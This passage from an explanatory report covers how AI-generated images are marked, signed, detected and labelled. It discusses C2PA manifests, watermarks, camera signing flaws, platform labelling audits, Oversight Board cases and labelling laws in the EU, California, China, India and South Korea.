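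OpenAI has attached Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata, to its images since 2024. In 2026, C2PA's certification programme accepted its product as a "conforming generator". OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to supported audio in July 2026, and in October it announced an extension of its provenance work to text in the EU, where the AI Act requires marking.

Cameras that can sign photographs include the Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, the Leica M11-P and the Nikon Z6III. All are aimed at professionals or serious amateurs. In May, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, adds trusted time-stamps and lets staff verify a picture's history. The system is limited at first to Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

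Phones matter more for everyday photographs and those taken by witnesses to sudden events. The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 signs its pictures, and TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that Google planned to extend this to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. These models are a small share of the world's phones.

Viewers can now use Gemini to check for SynthID watermarks and Content Credentials, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Google has also added SynthID checks to its search engine and the Chrome browser, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. These checks differ from asking a chatbot for its opinion of a picture, as when Grok called a fake photograph of an injured train passenger genuine.

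Social media platforms, where most people encounter doubtful pictures, have made the least visible progress. TechSpot reports that Instagram was due to support C2PA, and California will require large platforms to keep provenance records, where technically feasible, from January 2027. Platforms that display provenance do so in very different ways, and Young and colleagues argue that this makes the information hard to understand. A record that survives the upload is still of little use if a viewer has to download the picture and find a separate website to read it.

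### When the signing device is not secure

A manifest's reliability depends on how well the signer protects the key and the software that writes the statements. When ChatGPT makes an image, the signing happens in a data centre, where specialists guard the key and have good reason to keep the system trustworthy. But when a camera or computer signs an image, its owner controls the device and may be the person trying to cheat.

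Manifests are hardest to secure on ordinary computers, because an owner with full control can alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the private key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key to attach a valid signature to false statements. Later checks would all succeed, because nothing would have changed since the signing.

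Phones are safer because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has bypassed the system's normal restrictions, and can protect the signing program from other apps. Phones can also produce cryptographic evidence that the expected program is running unaltered. Some expensive cameras contain a protected chip, but simpler ones offer much less protection. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device can't support confident results unless its maker builds in a secure enclave, an isolated area of hardware that handles the key and the signing.

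Nikon's first attempt at signing photographs shows that a flawed camera system can give a fake image a valid signature. On 27 August 2025 the company released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Eight days later it confirmed a flaw and then suspended the service. Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the flaw, had first obtained a valid signature for a picture from a camera without a certificate. He later got his own Z6III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon withdrew every certificate it had issued, as described in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

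This did not fully solve the problem, because cameras that already held a certificate could go on signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's online service. The available validation tools also did not check by default whether a certificate had been withdrawn, so they still accepted the forged pictures. When Horshack turned the check on, his pictures failed validation. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic, and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

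The flaw also harmed honest photographers. Nikon told customers that the credentials on pictures they had already taken could no longer serve as proof of origin. A time-stamp can normally protect signatures made before a key was stolen, but these cameras had been vulnerable from the first day, so there was no earlier period whose signatures could be trusted.

C2PA's conformance programme, which began in 2025, is meant to make such failures rarer and easier to contain. It tests whether products that create or validate manifests, and organisations that issue certificates, meet the specification, and it publishes a register of those that pass. It also sets the rules for withdrawing certificates and updating the list of trusted issuers. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can record how secure the signing device is, which would let software treat a manifest from a well-protected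 phone differently from one made on an ordinary computer.

Security levels are a sensible improvement, but there is no agreed way to show them to the public. One platform might display them, another might hide all manifests with a low level, and a third might ignore them. Most viewers are unlikely to know what a security level means, so app designers will probably decide how much to trust a weak signature.

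### Privacy and witnesses without credentials

A record of a picture's origin can endanger the person who took it. Microsoft Research names retaliation, coercion and unwanted tracking as risks for people who sign their work. Someone who films police violence may need the public to believe the footage without the police learning who shot it. If a camera used the same certificate for every picture, an investigator could link an anonymous protest photograph to holiday pictures on a public account, even without a name in the record.

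Supporters of the standard reply that it doesn't require a name. The basic signature identifies the device or software, and a photographer who wants credit can add a separate signed statement of identity, using the format in Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*. An update manifest can also remove a sensitive assertion, such as a location, before publication. These measures address concerns about names better than concerns about tracking. To reduce tracking, Microsoft Research is working on pseudonymous and anonymous signatures, which would let a viewer confirm that a trusted signer made the record without learning which one. The team has released a prototype, but it is an addition to the current certificate system rather than part of it.

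A second objection concerns people who can't supply any record. A missing manifest means almost nothing at present, but it would mean much more if most genuine photographs carried one. Suppose that 90% of genuine news photographs had a valid camera manifest and no fakes did. A missing manifest would then have a likelihood ratio of 10, and would raise the probability that a picture was fake from 50% to 91%. The 10% of genuine photographs without a manifest would face far more suspicion than they do today, and many of them would come from people with old phones, or from places where using a signing device is dangerous. Saeed Ismail, the young man in Gaza whom strangers took for an AI creation, could have been one of those people.

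Young and colleagues take this risk seriously, citing people who record human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. They suggest that apps should for now show only confident results, so that ordinary pictures don't all carry a warning. If viewers later expect a record, apps could show that a picture's origin can't be established, which is different from calling it fake. They also want companies to make secure signing available on more devices, including in places where the internet is unreliable or cut off.

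Wider access to signing tools would help, but signing is hardest to do well in the places that lack them. A witness without a connection has to rely on the phone's security alone, and can't get a time-stamp from an outside service until the connection returns. Better hardware makes the phone more secure, but only for people who can afford it. For other witnesses, the best available proof may still be a second photograph from another angle, a recognisable landmark or a willingness to answer questions.

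## Labels for viewers and the laws that require them

Few people will open a validation tool to check a picture in their news feed. They are more likely to see a label, a short notice that AI made or altered the picture. A label takes almost no effort to read, but somebody has to work out which pictures need one. In 2025 and 2026, several governments made this a legal duty.

### How a picture gets its label

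The simplest way to label AI content is to have the person who uploads it declare it. Large platforms let users do this, and some require it. TikTok requires visible labels on certain AI-generated pictures and sounds, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. Declarations work for people who use AI openly, but someone who wants a fake to pass for real has no reason to declare it.

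A platform can also read the file's metadata. ChatGPT attaches a C2PA manifest to the images it makes, and a platform that looks for manifests can add the label without asking anyone. Other generators use simpler fields. According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, Meta AI writes its notice into Digital Source Type, a property from an older metadata standard for photographs. The platform has to check the same field that the generator filled in. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images from Digital Source Type, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

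If the metadata is missing, software can check the picture itself for a watermark or use a detector to look for signs of AI generation. Since 1 June 2026, Meta's systems have scanned every advertisement on Facebook and Instagram and labelled images and video made with generative AI, including those made with other companies' tools. Advertisers can't opt out. Detectors also label some genuine pictures as AI-generated by mistake.

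The last source of labels is a moderator or fact-checker who decides that a particular post needs one. People can consider the caption, the account and the event, which the other methods mostly ignore, but they review very few posts.

### Labels about origin and labels about deception

A label can describe how someone made a picture, or it can warn that the picture may mislead. Meta has both kinds. Its "AI info" label concerns only the use of AI, while "High Risk AI" is for content that could deceive people on an important matter. An AI-generated advertisement for a sofa might need only "AI info". A genuine photograph of an old flood, posted as if it were taken today, is misleading but needs no AI label.

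A label's wording affects whether people take it to mean that a post was made with AI or that it is misleading. In *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which posts various terms applied to. People associated "AI generated" with the use of AI, whether or not the post was misleading, and associated "manipulated" and "deepfake" more with misleading posts. A platform that wants to tell people how a post was made should therefore avoid "manipulated", even where it is technically accurate.

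Labels about origin also work poorly for pictures that are partly real. In 2024 photographers complained that Facebook and Instagram had put "Made with AI" on real photographs that had only minor retouching. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. The new wording is harder to call false but less informative, because it covers both a photograph with a speck removed and an image of a scene that never happened.

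The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) treats labels as a way to inform people that content is artificial in origin, not to tell them whether it is trustworthy. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, has said he repeatedly has to make the same point to lawmakers. The distinction is sound, but many viewers probably don't make it. Someone trying to find out whether a bridge has collapsed may take a label saying that AI made the picture as a warning that the collapse didn't happen.

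### How often the labels appear

Journalists have tested the system by posting AI content and counting the labels. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported on more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its reporter posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67%. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 posts.

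The table also shows what a missing label would mean on each platform if half of the posts a viewer is wondering about were synthetic, all the synthetic posts came from the tools in the audit, and no genuine post got a label.

| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 | Chance that an unlabelled post is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 25% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 25% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 33% |
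| TikTok | about a third | 40% |
| Instagram | 14% | 46% |

The absence of a label on Instagram would therefore hardly change a viewer's estimate. The figures for the other platforms also overstate their performance, because someone who wants to deceive viewers can use a generator that leaves no marks.

Whether a post was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and even the device the reporter used to upload it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the content from OpenAI's models. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai site, although it sits on the steering committee of the group that develops them. Some labels were therefore missing more because of the generator than the platform.

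An earlier, larger Indicator audit, from October 2025, found worse results. Over three weeks, its reporters published 516 posts on the same five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved, and Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently.

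Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main promoters of C2PA, said in October that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally and show viewers nothing. If he is right, some labels are missing because platforms chose not to display them, not because of a technical obstacle. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thinks the platforms could adopt the standard tomorrow if they made it a priority.

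These audits tested an easy case. The reporters used well-known generators and made no effort to hide anything, and many of the files they posted carried a mark. The rates would presumably be lower for screenshots, copies of copies, and images from models that people run on their own computers. But both audits were done before the main legal deadlines of 2026, and OpenAI did not begin adding SynthID watermarks until May, so a repeat at the end of the year could produce quite different results.

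### What Meta's Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has examined several posts that went unlabelled. These cases help explain how labels come to be missing, but they can't show how often that happens, because the Board picks cases it considers important.

In the most recent case, a Facebook page posted a video in January 2026 of an AI-generated monk who appeared to be taking part in the "Walk for Peace", a real walk that Buddhist monks were then making through the southern United States. He described the hardship of the walk, and the caption asked for support and linked to a page selling subscriptions. Three users reported the video as a scam, and each time Meta's reviewers left it up. The Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026), published on 8 December, upheld that decision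 but found that the video should have had an "AI info" label.

The page disclosed that it was an "AI narrator" only in its profile and on the subscription site. A majority of the Board counted these disclaimers in the page's favour when deciding whether the post was fraudulent. A minority found them unconvincing because viewers had to click through to find them. Whether or not the post was fraudulent, the minority seems to be right about the viewers, since a disclosure on another page does little for somebody who sees only the video.

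In September the Oversight Board decided a case about a realistic AI video that made a Scottish councillor appear to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She and another person reported the video, but no human at Meta reviewed their reports or later appeals. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules and did not merit an AI label. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the majority of the Board ordered the video's removal as hate speech and added that it would have needed a "High Risk AI" label if it had been allowed to stay.

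Board members disagreed about that last point. One minority thought a "High Risk" label was too restrictive for political speech and preferred "AI info". Another minority would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

The case with the largest audience came from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. A Facebook page that posed as a news source, run by someone in the Philippines, posted an AI video of ruined buildings in Haifa that drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it, even though Agence France-Presse had already exposed a very similar video on TikTok. Meta copies a fact-checker's rating only to identical and nearly identical posts, and this one may have differed too much.

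The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* traces the weakness of Meta's "AI info" label for video to its dependence on users' own declarations or escalation to the company's policy team, which happens infrequently. Neither could be expected to catch a page that existed to attract views. Meta found signs of abuse in the accounts behind the page only after the Board asked about them, and then removed the page.

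The Board recommended that Meta adopt separate rules for AI content, apply many more high-risk labels, and show viewers Content Credentials whenever they exist. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Meta replied that it had partially implemented three of the recommendations and was exploring better credentials, detection tools and watermarks. The councillor's case suggests that the threshold for a label was still high six months after the Haifa decision.

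European fact-checkers also want a lower threshold for labelling. In a comment on an AI video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, their network, EFCSN (2026), argues that an informative label should appear whenever a post could reasonably mislead a significant part of the public. Meta reserves its stronger labels for particularly high risks. The fact-checkers' rule would put more labels on satire and harmless pictures, and whether that matters depends on how labels affect viewers.

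### What a label does to belief

Labelling some fakes can make the others more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using news headlines with pictures in the style of Facebook posts. When no headline had a warning, participants said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. A second group, who saw warnings on some of the false headlines, said they would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without a warning. Some of them apparently took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story.

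Whether such a system helps overall depends on how many fakes get a label. Let L be the labelled share. If these rates stayed fixed, people would consider sharing, on average, this percentage of the false headlines:

16.1L + 36.2(1 − L)

This is lower than the original 29.8% only if L is above about 0.32. In the March audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest were well above that level, TikTok was close to it, and Instagram was far below. The comparison is rough because people who rarely see a label probably draw weaker conclusions when one is missing, and a notice about AI is milder than a warning that a story is false. But it suggests that an incomplete labelling scheme could be less effective than it appears.

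A third group in the same experiment saw "verified" marks on some true headlines as well as warnings on false ones. They were willing to share 26.9% of unmarked false headlines, slightly less than people who saw no labels. When both kinds of headline could have a mark, a missing mark no longer implied that a story was true. The equivalent for pictures would be to display the credentials of genuine photographs as well as AI labels. That would reduce the false reassurance, but it would put witnesses whose phones can't sign photographs at some disadvantage.

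Labels also make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false, and even when a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

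Participants were sceptical mainly because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story without human involvement. A label that showed how much AI had done might therefore cause less distrust of accurate content. Labels may affect photographs differently from headlines, because people treat a photograph as evidence that an event happened, and an AI-generated picture does not provide that evidence. Viewers are therefore right to stop treating a synthetic picture as evidence, even if the event took place, whereas it is a mistake to distrust a true story because AI worded it.

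The damage would be greater if a real photograph got an AI label because of a minor edit or a detector's false alarm. A person caught on camera could even get the label deliberately by running the photograph through an AI editing tool before spreading it.

Even a correct label that people believe may not fully remove a fake's influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many people still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who accepted that the video was a deepfake.

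This fits the study of faces that participants presumed to be deepfakes, in which angry expressions had about as much emotional effect as real ones. A video of a confession is a strong stimulus, and a label might work better or worse on a still image in a news feed. Still, the result suggests that disclosure does not fully remedy the harm to the person shown. The Scottish councillor would have had reason to want her video removed and not just labelled.

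The form of the alert can change how well it works. In the second part of their study of browsing conditions, Josephs and colleagues compared a written notice from a detector with a display that exaggerated the flaws in a deepfake until the face looked distorted. The distortion led more people to accept the detector's verdict and made them more confident in their answers. It would be a crude way to label ordinary AI pictures, and if the detector mistook a real video for a fake, it would distort the face of the person in it. It might work better than a small grey tag on a known deepfake that a platform decides to leave up.

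All these experiments were designed so that participants could see the label. On a phone, fewer people will see a label that is inside a menu or appears only after a tap, so the effects outside the experiments, good and bad, are likely to be smaller.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate labelling duties for providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. The marking methods must be effective, compatible with other systems, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, and Article 50(5) requires the disclosure to be clear and to reach people no later than their first exposure.

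These duties began on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law passed that summer, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to bring systems already on the market into line with the marking rule. That transitional period has ended, and it did not cover deployers. Content published before the duties began does not need a label, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a gentler rule for smaller companies.

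These rules have exceptions. Police can use deepfakes without labelling them in criminal investigations where the law allows it. An obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work must still reveal that it contains a deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The marking rule doesn't apply to standard editing.

The most important limit is the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If the fake picture of Carlisle Bridge had appeared in an EU country and a private individual had made it for fun, the company behind the generator would have had to mark the file, but the individual would have had no duty under Article 50 to label the post.

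#### The code of practice

The Act doesn't specify how to mark an image, but the code of practice does. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Others must persuade the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

Because no single technique is good enough, the code requires at least two layers of marking on images: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Fingerprints are optional and can't replace either. Signatories must also try to preserve marks already on images that people feed into their systems. They must not offer tools designed to defeat the marking, and they must forbid users to remove metadata marks. For open-source models, which anyone can download, a note in the documentation can replace that ban.

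Each signatory of the code must offer a free way to check for its marks. The result must show whether it came from metadata, a watermark or something else, so that users can tell strong evidence from weak. Small providers may charge heavy users, but journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and public authorities get unlimited free access. Google's public SynthID Detector doesn't allow bulk queries, so Google, a signatory, would have to give these groups another way to check.

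The code describes detectors that work without marks as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards and lets companies restrict the detectors' results to verified experts.

For deployers, the code provides an icon built around the letters "AI". It should be visible at once, without a click or close attention, for example in the top right corner of the image. Where possible, it should be part of the image itself so that copies keep it. The monk's disclaimers would have failed this test. The code also encourages signatories to add a second layer that distinguishes "generated" from "modified" and identifies what changed. Unfortunately, this layer is optional, even though its detail would be the most useful part of the label for real photographs with small edits.

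By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, 103 of whom had signed the providers' section, according to the European Commission. The signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Midjourney, whose pictures appear in many of the experiments on human detection, was not on the list, but it must still obey the Act if it serves people in the EU.

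#### The missing platform

Article 50 puts no duty on a social media platform that merely carries other people's pictures. The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata and to offer the icon in their upload screens. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may take against serious risks to society. This gives regulators some leverage, but it does not require a visible label on every marked picture.

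A generator could thus comply perfectly with Article 50 and the mark could still remain invisible to everyone who sees the picture on Instagram.

### California and three Asian countries

Other laws put more of the burden on platforms. The table gives their main requirements for images.

| Law | Who must mark | Who must inform viewers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers, from 2 August 2026 (older systems from 2 December) | Professional deployers of deepfakes |
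| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with more than a million monthly users, from 2 August 2026; makers of cameras and phones, from 2028 | Large platforms, from 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | Providers, from 1 September 2025 | Providers, platforms and the users who post |
| India's amended IT rules | Services that create synthetic media, from 20 February 2026 | The same services; large social media platforms |
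| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses, from 22 January 2026 | AI businesses |

#### California

California's law first applied to the companies that make generators. They must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video and sound recording their systems produce, naming the company, the system and the time of creation, and provide a free tool that reads it. They must also offer a visible label, but the user decides whether to include it, so someone who wants to deceive can leave it out. A violation can cost the company $5,000 a day.

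A 2025 amendment extended the law in stages to large platforms, sites that distribute AI models, and makers of cameras and phones. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, tell viewers when it shows that a picture came from AI or from a camera, and let them inspect it. Where technically feasible, platforms must not knowingly remove this data. Sites that distribute AI models must not knowingly offer generators that fail to add the disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must include an option to record provenance data and switch it on by default.

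California is therefore the only one of the five to require help for people who want to prove that a photograph is genuine. Viewers there will still have to spot a platform's notice and interpret it, and pictures without provenance data will get no notice.

#### China

China gives platforms the most detailed instructions. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require a visible label on content that might confuse the public and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI content when they post it. The platform then checks the file and chooses one of three labels for viewers. If it finds the hidden label, it tells viewers that AI made the content. If there is no hidden label but the user has declared the content, it labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform finds traces of AI, it labels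 the content as suspected AI-generated.

This is a sensible way to express uncertainty, because a hidden mark is much stronger evidence than a detector's score. But viewers may read "suspected" as "fake", which would be unfair when a genuine photograph has set off the detector. The measures also let a user ask a provider for content without the visible label, as long as the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. This exception protects film-makers and designers, and investigators can use the record if someone abuses it.

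#### India

India's rules cover synthetic pictures, sound and video that seem real. Services that create them must add a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with an identifier. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and display a label on synthetic uploads. Routine editing in good faith is exempt.

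Larger platforms must check users' answers about whether their uploads are synthetic, and a platform that accepted every "no" would not comply. But the software available for checking often misses synthetic images and sometimes flags real ones. Smaller platforms have no such duty, so their users have to rely on whatever label the generator added.

#### South Korea

South Korean law requires businesses that offer AI products and services to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and to label its output. For realistic images, sound or video, people must be able to recognise the notice clearly. The law places no duty on someone who only uses the product to make a picture, or on the platform where the picture appears, so for now Korean viewers depend largely on the business's label still being there when they see it. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year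 before it imposes fines.

None of the five laws requires a mark showing whether a picture is a truthful record of an event, so a real photograph with a false caption needs no mark.

### Whether the laws demand the impossible

California requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports Microsoft's warning that technology can't meet some requirements of this kind, because attackers can remove both visible and invisible marks. Microsoft also worries that faulty systems rushed out to meet a deadline could turn the public against authentication in general.

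Young and colleagues, who wrote the Microsoft report, do not oppose regulation, but they want lawmakers to start with methods that are ready and raise expectations as better ones become available at scale. They also recommend one standard visible mark that people everywhere would interpret the same way, since attackers will inevitably copy and remove it. The laws of 2026 are leading instead to different marks, with an EU icon, three Chinese labels and each platform's own design.

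Microsoft sells AI systems and would have to obey these laws, so it benefits from modest expectations. Its technical point is still correct, regardless of what the law requires.

The statutes are less absolute than the quoted phrase suggests. California adds "to the extent technically feasible", and Article 50 has a similar qualification, so a company doesn't break the law just because a skilled attacker removes its mark. But somebody has to decide what is feasible. A regulator could reasonably accept a watermark that survives screenshots and compression but not a determined expert. It should not accept metadata alone, because a screenshot destroys metadata and better methods are in everyday use.

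The case for requiring marks anyway is that most people who spread synthetic images are not experts. Hany Farid, who took no part in the Microsoft study, told MIT Technology Review that industry-wide adoption would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public. He expects governments and sophisticated individuals to get round the marks, but thinks it worthwhile to stop a large share of the rest. However, a missing label can make a fake look real.

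There is also little evidence that companies would label this content reliably without a law. By March 2026 the five platforms had had about two years to act on their promises. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled two thirds of the test posts, and most platforms had improved, so David Evan Harris, who helped to write California's law, was too sweeping when he concluded from the audit that voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Instagram's result supports him better. It labelled only 14% of the posts, and its failures can't be blamed on unbeatable attackers because the test didn't involve any.

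Whether platforms look for watermarks and show viewers the result seems to matter more than whether the marks are permanent. A watermark that experts can defeat would still identify millions of ordinary AI pictures if platforms did both. China and India already require large platforms to do something similar, and California will from January. The EU has the most elaborate rules for marking AI content, but its rules for showing those marks to viewers are the weakest.

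Laws also can't do much about models that people run on their own computers, where users can leave the marks out. The EU code partly allows for this by relaxing its security requirements for signing keys when a model runs locally. California's rule for sites that distribute models will make unmarked generators harder to find, but copies already in circulation will remain.

Enforcement will depend on measurement. The EU code calls for signatories to test their marks. Until recognised public benchmarks exist, a company may rely on its own documented tests, subject to review by the authorities. Outside tests can be simple, as the March audit took a few weeks and used some ordinary accounts and about 200 pictures and videos.

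## How the safeguards are combined, and what is left for people to decide

Manifests get lost, watermarks exist only where a company adds them, and detectors miss images from unfamiliar generators. The usual answer is a layered strategy, which combines several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. People still have to decide which check comes first and what to do when two checks give conflicting results.

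### From manifest to watermark to fingerprint

Young and colleagues propose running the checks in a fixed order in their Microsoft report. Software first looks for a C2PA manifest in the file. If the signature is valid and the image matches the hash in the manifest, it stops. Otherwise it looks for a watermark containing an identification number, uses the number to fetch a stored copy of the manifest, and compares the image with the hash in that copy. If this fails too, the software computes a fingerprint of the image and searches a database for a similar picture.

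The team then listed the combined results that these checks could produce for an image that had all three protections when it left a secure data centre. The manifest can be missing, fail to match the image, or match it. The watermark can lead to a stored manifest that matches the image, to one that doesn't, or to none. The decoder may also find no watermark, or an error may stop it from running. The fingerprint check has the same five possible results. That makes 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations, of which the report lists 60. Most of the other 15 are impossible. For example, if a watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches the image exactly, the fingerprint must match as well.

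| Verdict | Combinations | Confidence | What has usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media validates | 16 | High | The attached manifest is valid and matches the image |
| Match | 4 | High | The attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored one that matches |
| Possible match | 8 | Low | Only the fingerprint leads to a matching record, and a person has to compare the pictures |
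| Media modified | 10 | Low | The software finds a record, but the image has changed since the signing |
| Indeterminate | 22 | Low or none | The checks find nothing usable or contradict each other |

In the 20 high-confidence combinations, either the attached manifest matches the image or a watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. Both cases depend on the hash, and the watermark only helps to find a lost record. A third of the combinations give high confidence, but far fewer than a third of images would, because the combinations are not equally likely. Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no result until C2PA is more common.

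A valid manifest can prove only that the image and the signer's statements are unchanged, so "high confidence" here covers only that. The team vouches for the truth of those statements only when the image was made and signed in a secure data centre.

In six of the eight "possible matches", the checks contradict each other. For instance, an image may be an exact copy of a watermarked original yet have no readable watermark. That suggests an error or an attack, so asking a person to look makes sense. In the other two, the watermark check failed to run. The caution seems excessive there, because an exact hash match is equally strong evidence however the software found the record.

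### What to show viewers and what to leave to investigators

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Suppose a watermark leads to a newspaper's signed photograph, but the hashes differ. The mismatch shows that the picture was changed, but not whether a website compressed it or a forger replaced a face. A matching fingerprint can't rule out forgery either, because a small edit can alter what the picture means without changing the fingerprint. Viewers who saw the newspaper's name beside a forged version might trust it more than if they had seen no record.

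An investigator can do more with the same result. If the stored record includes a small copy of the original, the investigator can compare it with the altered picture to see what changed. Journalists and human-rights groups also treat such a result as one part of a longer inquiry, so they are less likely to rely on it too heavily.

The rule works well for a claim such as "this is the photograph the newspaper published". It is too strict if the viewer only wants to know whether AI was used to make the picture. A SynthID mark is still informative after a website has compressed the image and broken the hash, because ordinary compression doesn't add a watermark. A tool could report that the picture contains a mark from Google's AI without claiming that all of it is synthetic. The team allows this if the tool clearly separates weaker results from stronger ones.

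Social media would be the hardest place to apply the strict version, because platforms routinely compress pictures and neither high-confidence route works after compression. The team suggests that platforms explore signing a new manifest when they change an image. Without new manifests, a feed limited to high-confidence results would have very few to show.

### Detectors as the last line of defence

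Some images have no marks, either because somebody removed them or because the generator never added any. Young and colleagues regard detectors as a last resort when marks have been removed, and as the main defence against malicious use of open-source models. They speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be right about 95% of the time on images from known generators, if nobody has tried to fool them. Those are favourable conditions, and conventional detectors did much worse on the pictures from real posts in *WildAIGC-Bench*.

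The team also describes a paradox in which people trust a detector more the better it performs, so it does more damage when it misses a fake. Someone who gets a "real" verdict from a mediocre tool may keep checking, but might stop if an excellent tool gave the same verdict.

To make detectors harder to fool, Young and colleagues recommend sharing the detectors only with known partners, limiting the number of queries, and returning "real" or "fake" without a score. An attacker who sees the score can alter an image repeatedly and keep the changes that lower the score. In their experiments, training a detector on images altered to deceive it cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2%. They expect this to stop mainly the less sophisticated attackers.

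Hiding the score also prevents honest users from telling a borderline case from a clear one. A developer could partly make up for this by publishing the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate on realistic images. Users can work out from those two rates how much a verdict should change their minds, and the rates don't help an attacker with any particular picture.

### How a true record can discredit a real photograph

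A reversal attack is an attempt to make real media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear real, to people who check it. One of Young and colleagues' examples requires no forgery. The attacker takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as erasing a small object in the background. The tool adds a watermark and signs a manifest, which correctly records that AI modified part of the image. The attacker then invites people to check the picture.

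A checker that reads only the watermark might report that a photograph of a real event is "AI-generated or modified". That is accurate, but it would lead many viewers to conclude that the event never happened. If the checker also outlined the edited area, viewers could see that the AI changed a patch of sky and did not alter the people.

The outline helps because software can locate an edit more easily than it can judge whether the edit matters. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The two parked vehicles missing from the fire-hazard photograph in *WildAIGC-Bench* took up only part of the scene, but the dispute was about them. A person who knows what the photograph is supposed to prove can see at once that their absence matters.

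This defence works only if the editing tool records the edited area, the platform preserves the record, and viewers look at it. An attacker can also post a screenshot of the words "AI-modified" without the outline.

Attackers can exploit detectors in a similar way. An attacker can use a real photograph to generate a close synthetic imitation, have a detector correctly flag it as synthetic, and present the result as proof that the original is fake. The altered picture of the injured man at Al Shifa Hospital had much the same effect without a detector, because viewers could see the third leg for themselves. Checking the imitation more carefully doesn't help, because it really is fake, so someone has to find the original.

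Conversely, an attacker can sign a false record that a synthetic image came from a camera, perhaps using a stolen certificate. A checker can reject the record only if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Unsigned metadata is even easier to falsify, so Young and colleagues think public tools should ignore it. They worry that laws such as California's, which refer to any widely adopted standard, may instead lead platforms to display this metadata.

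### When a valid manifest and a watermark disagree

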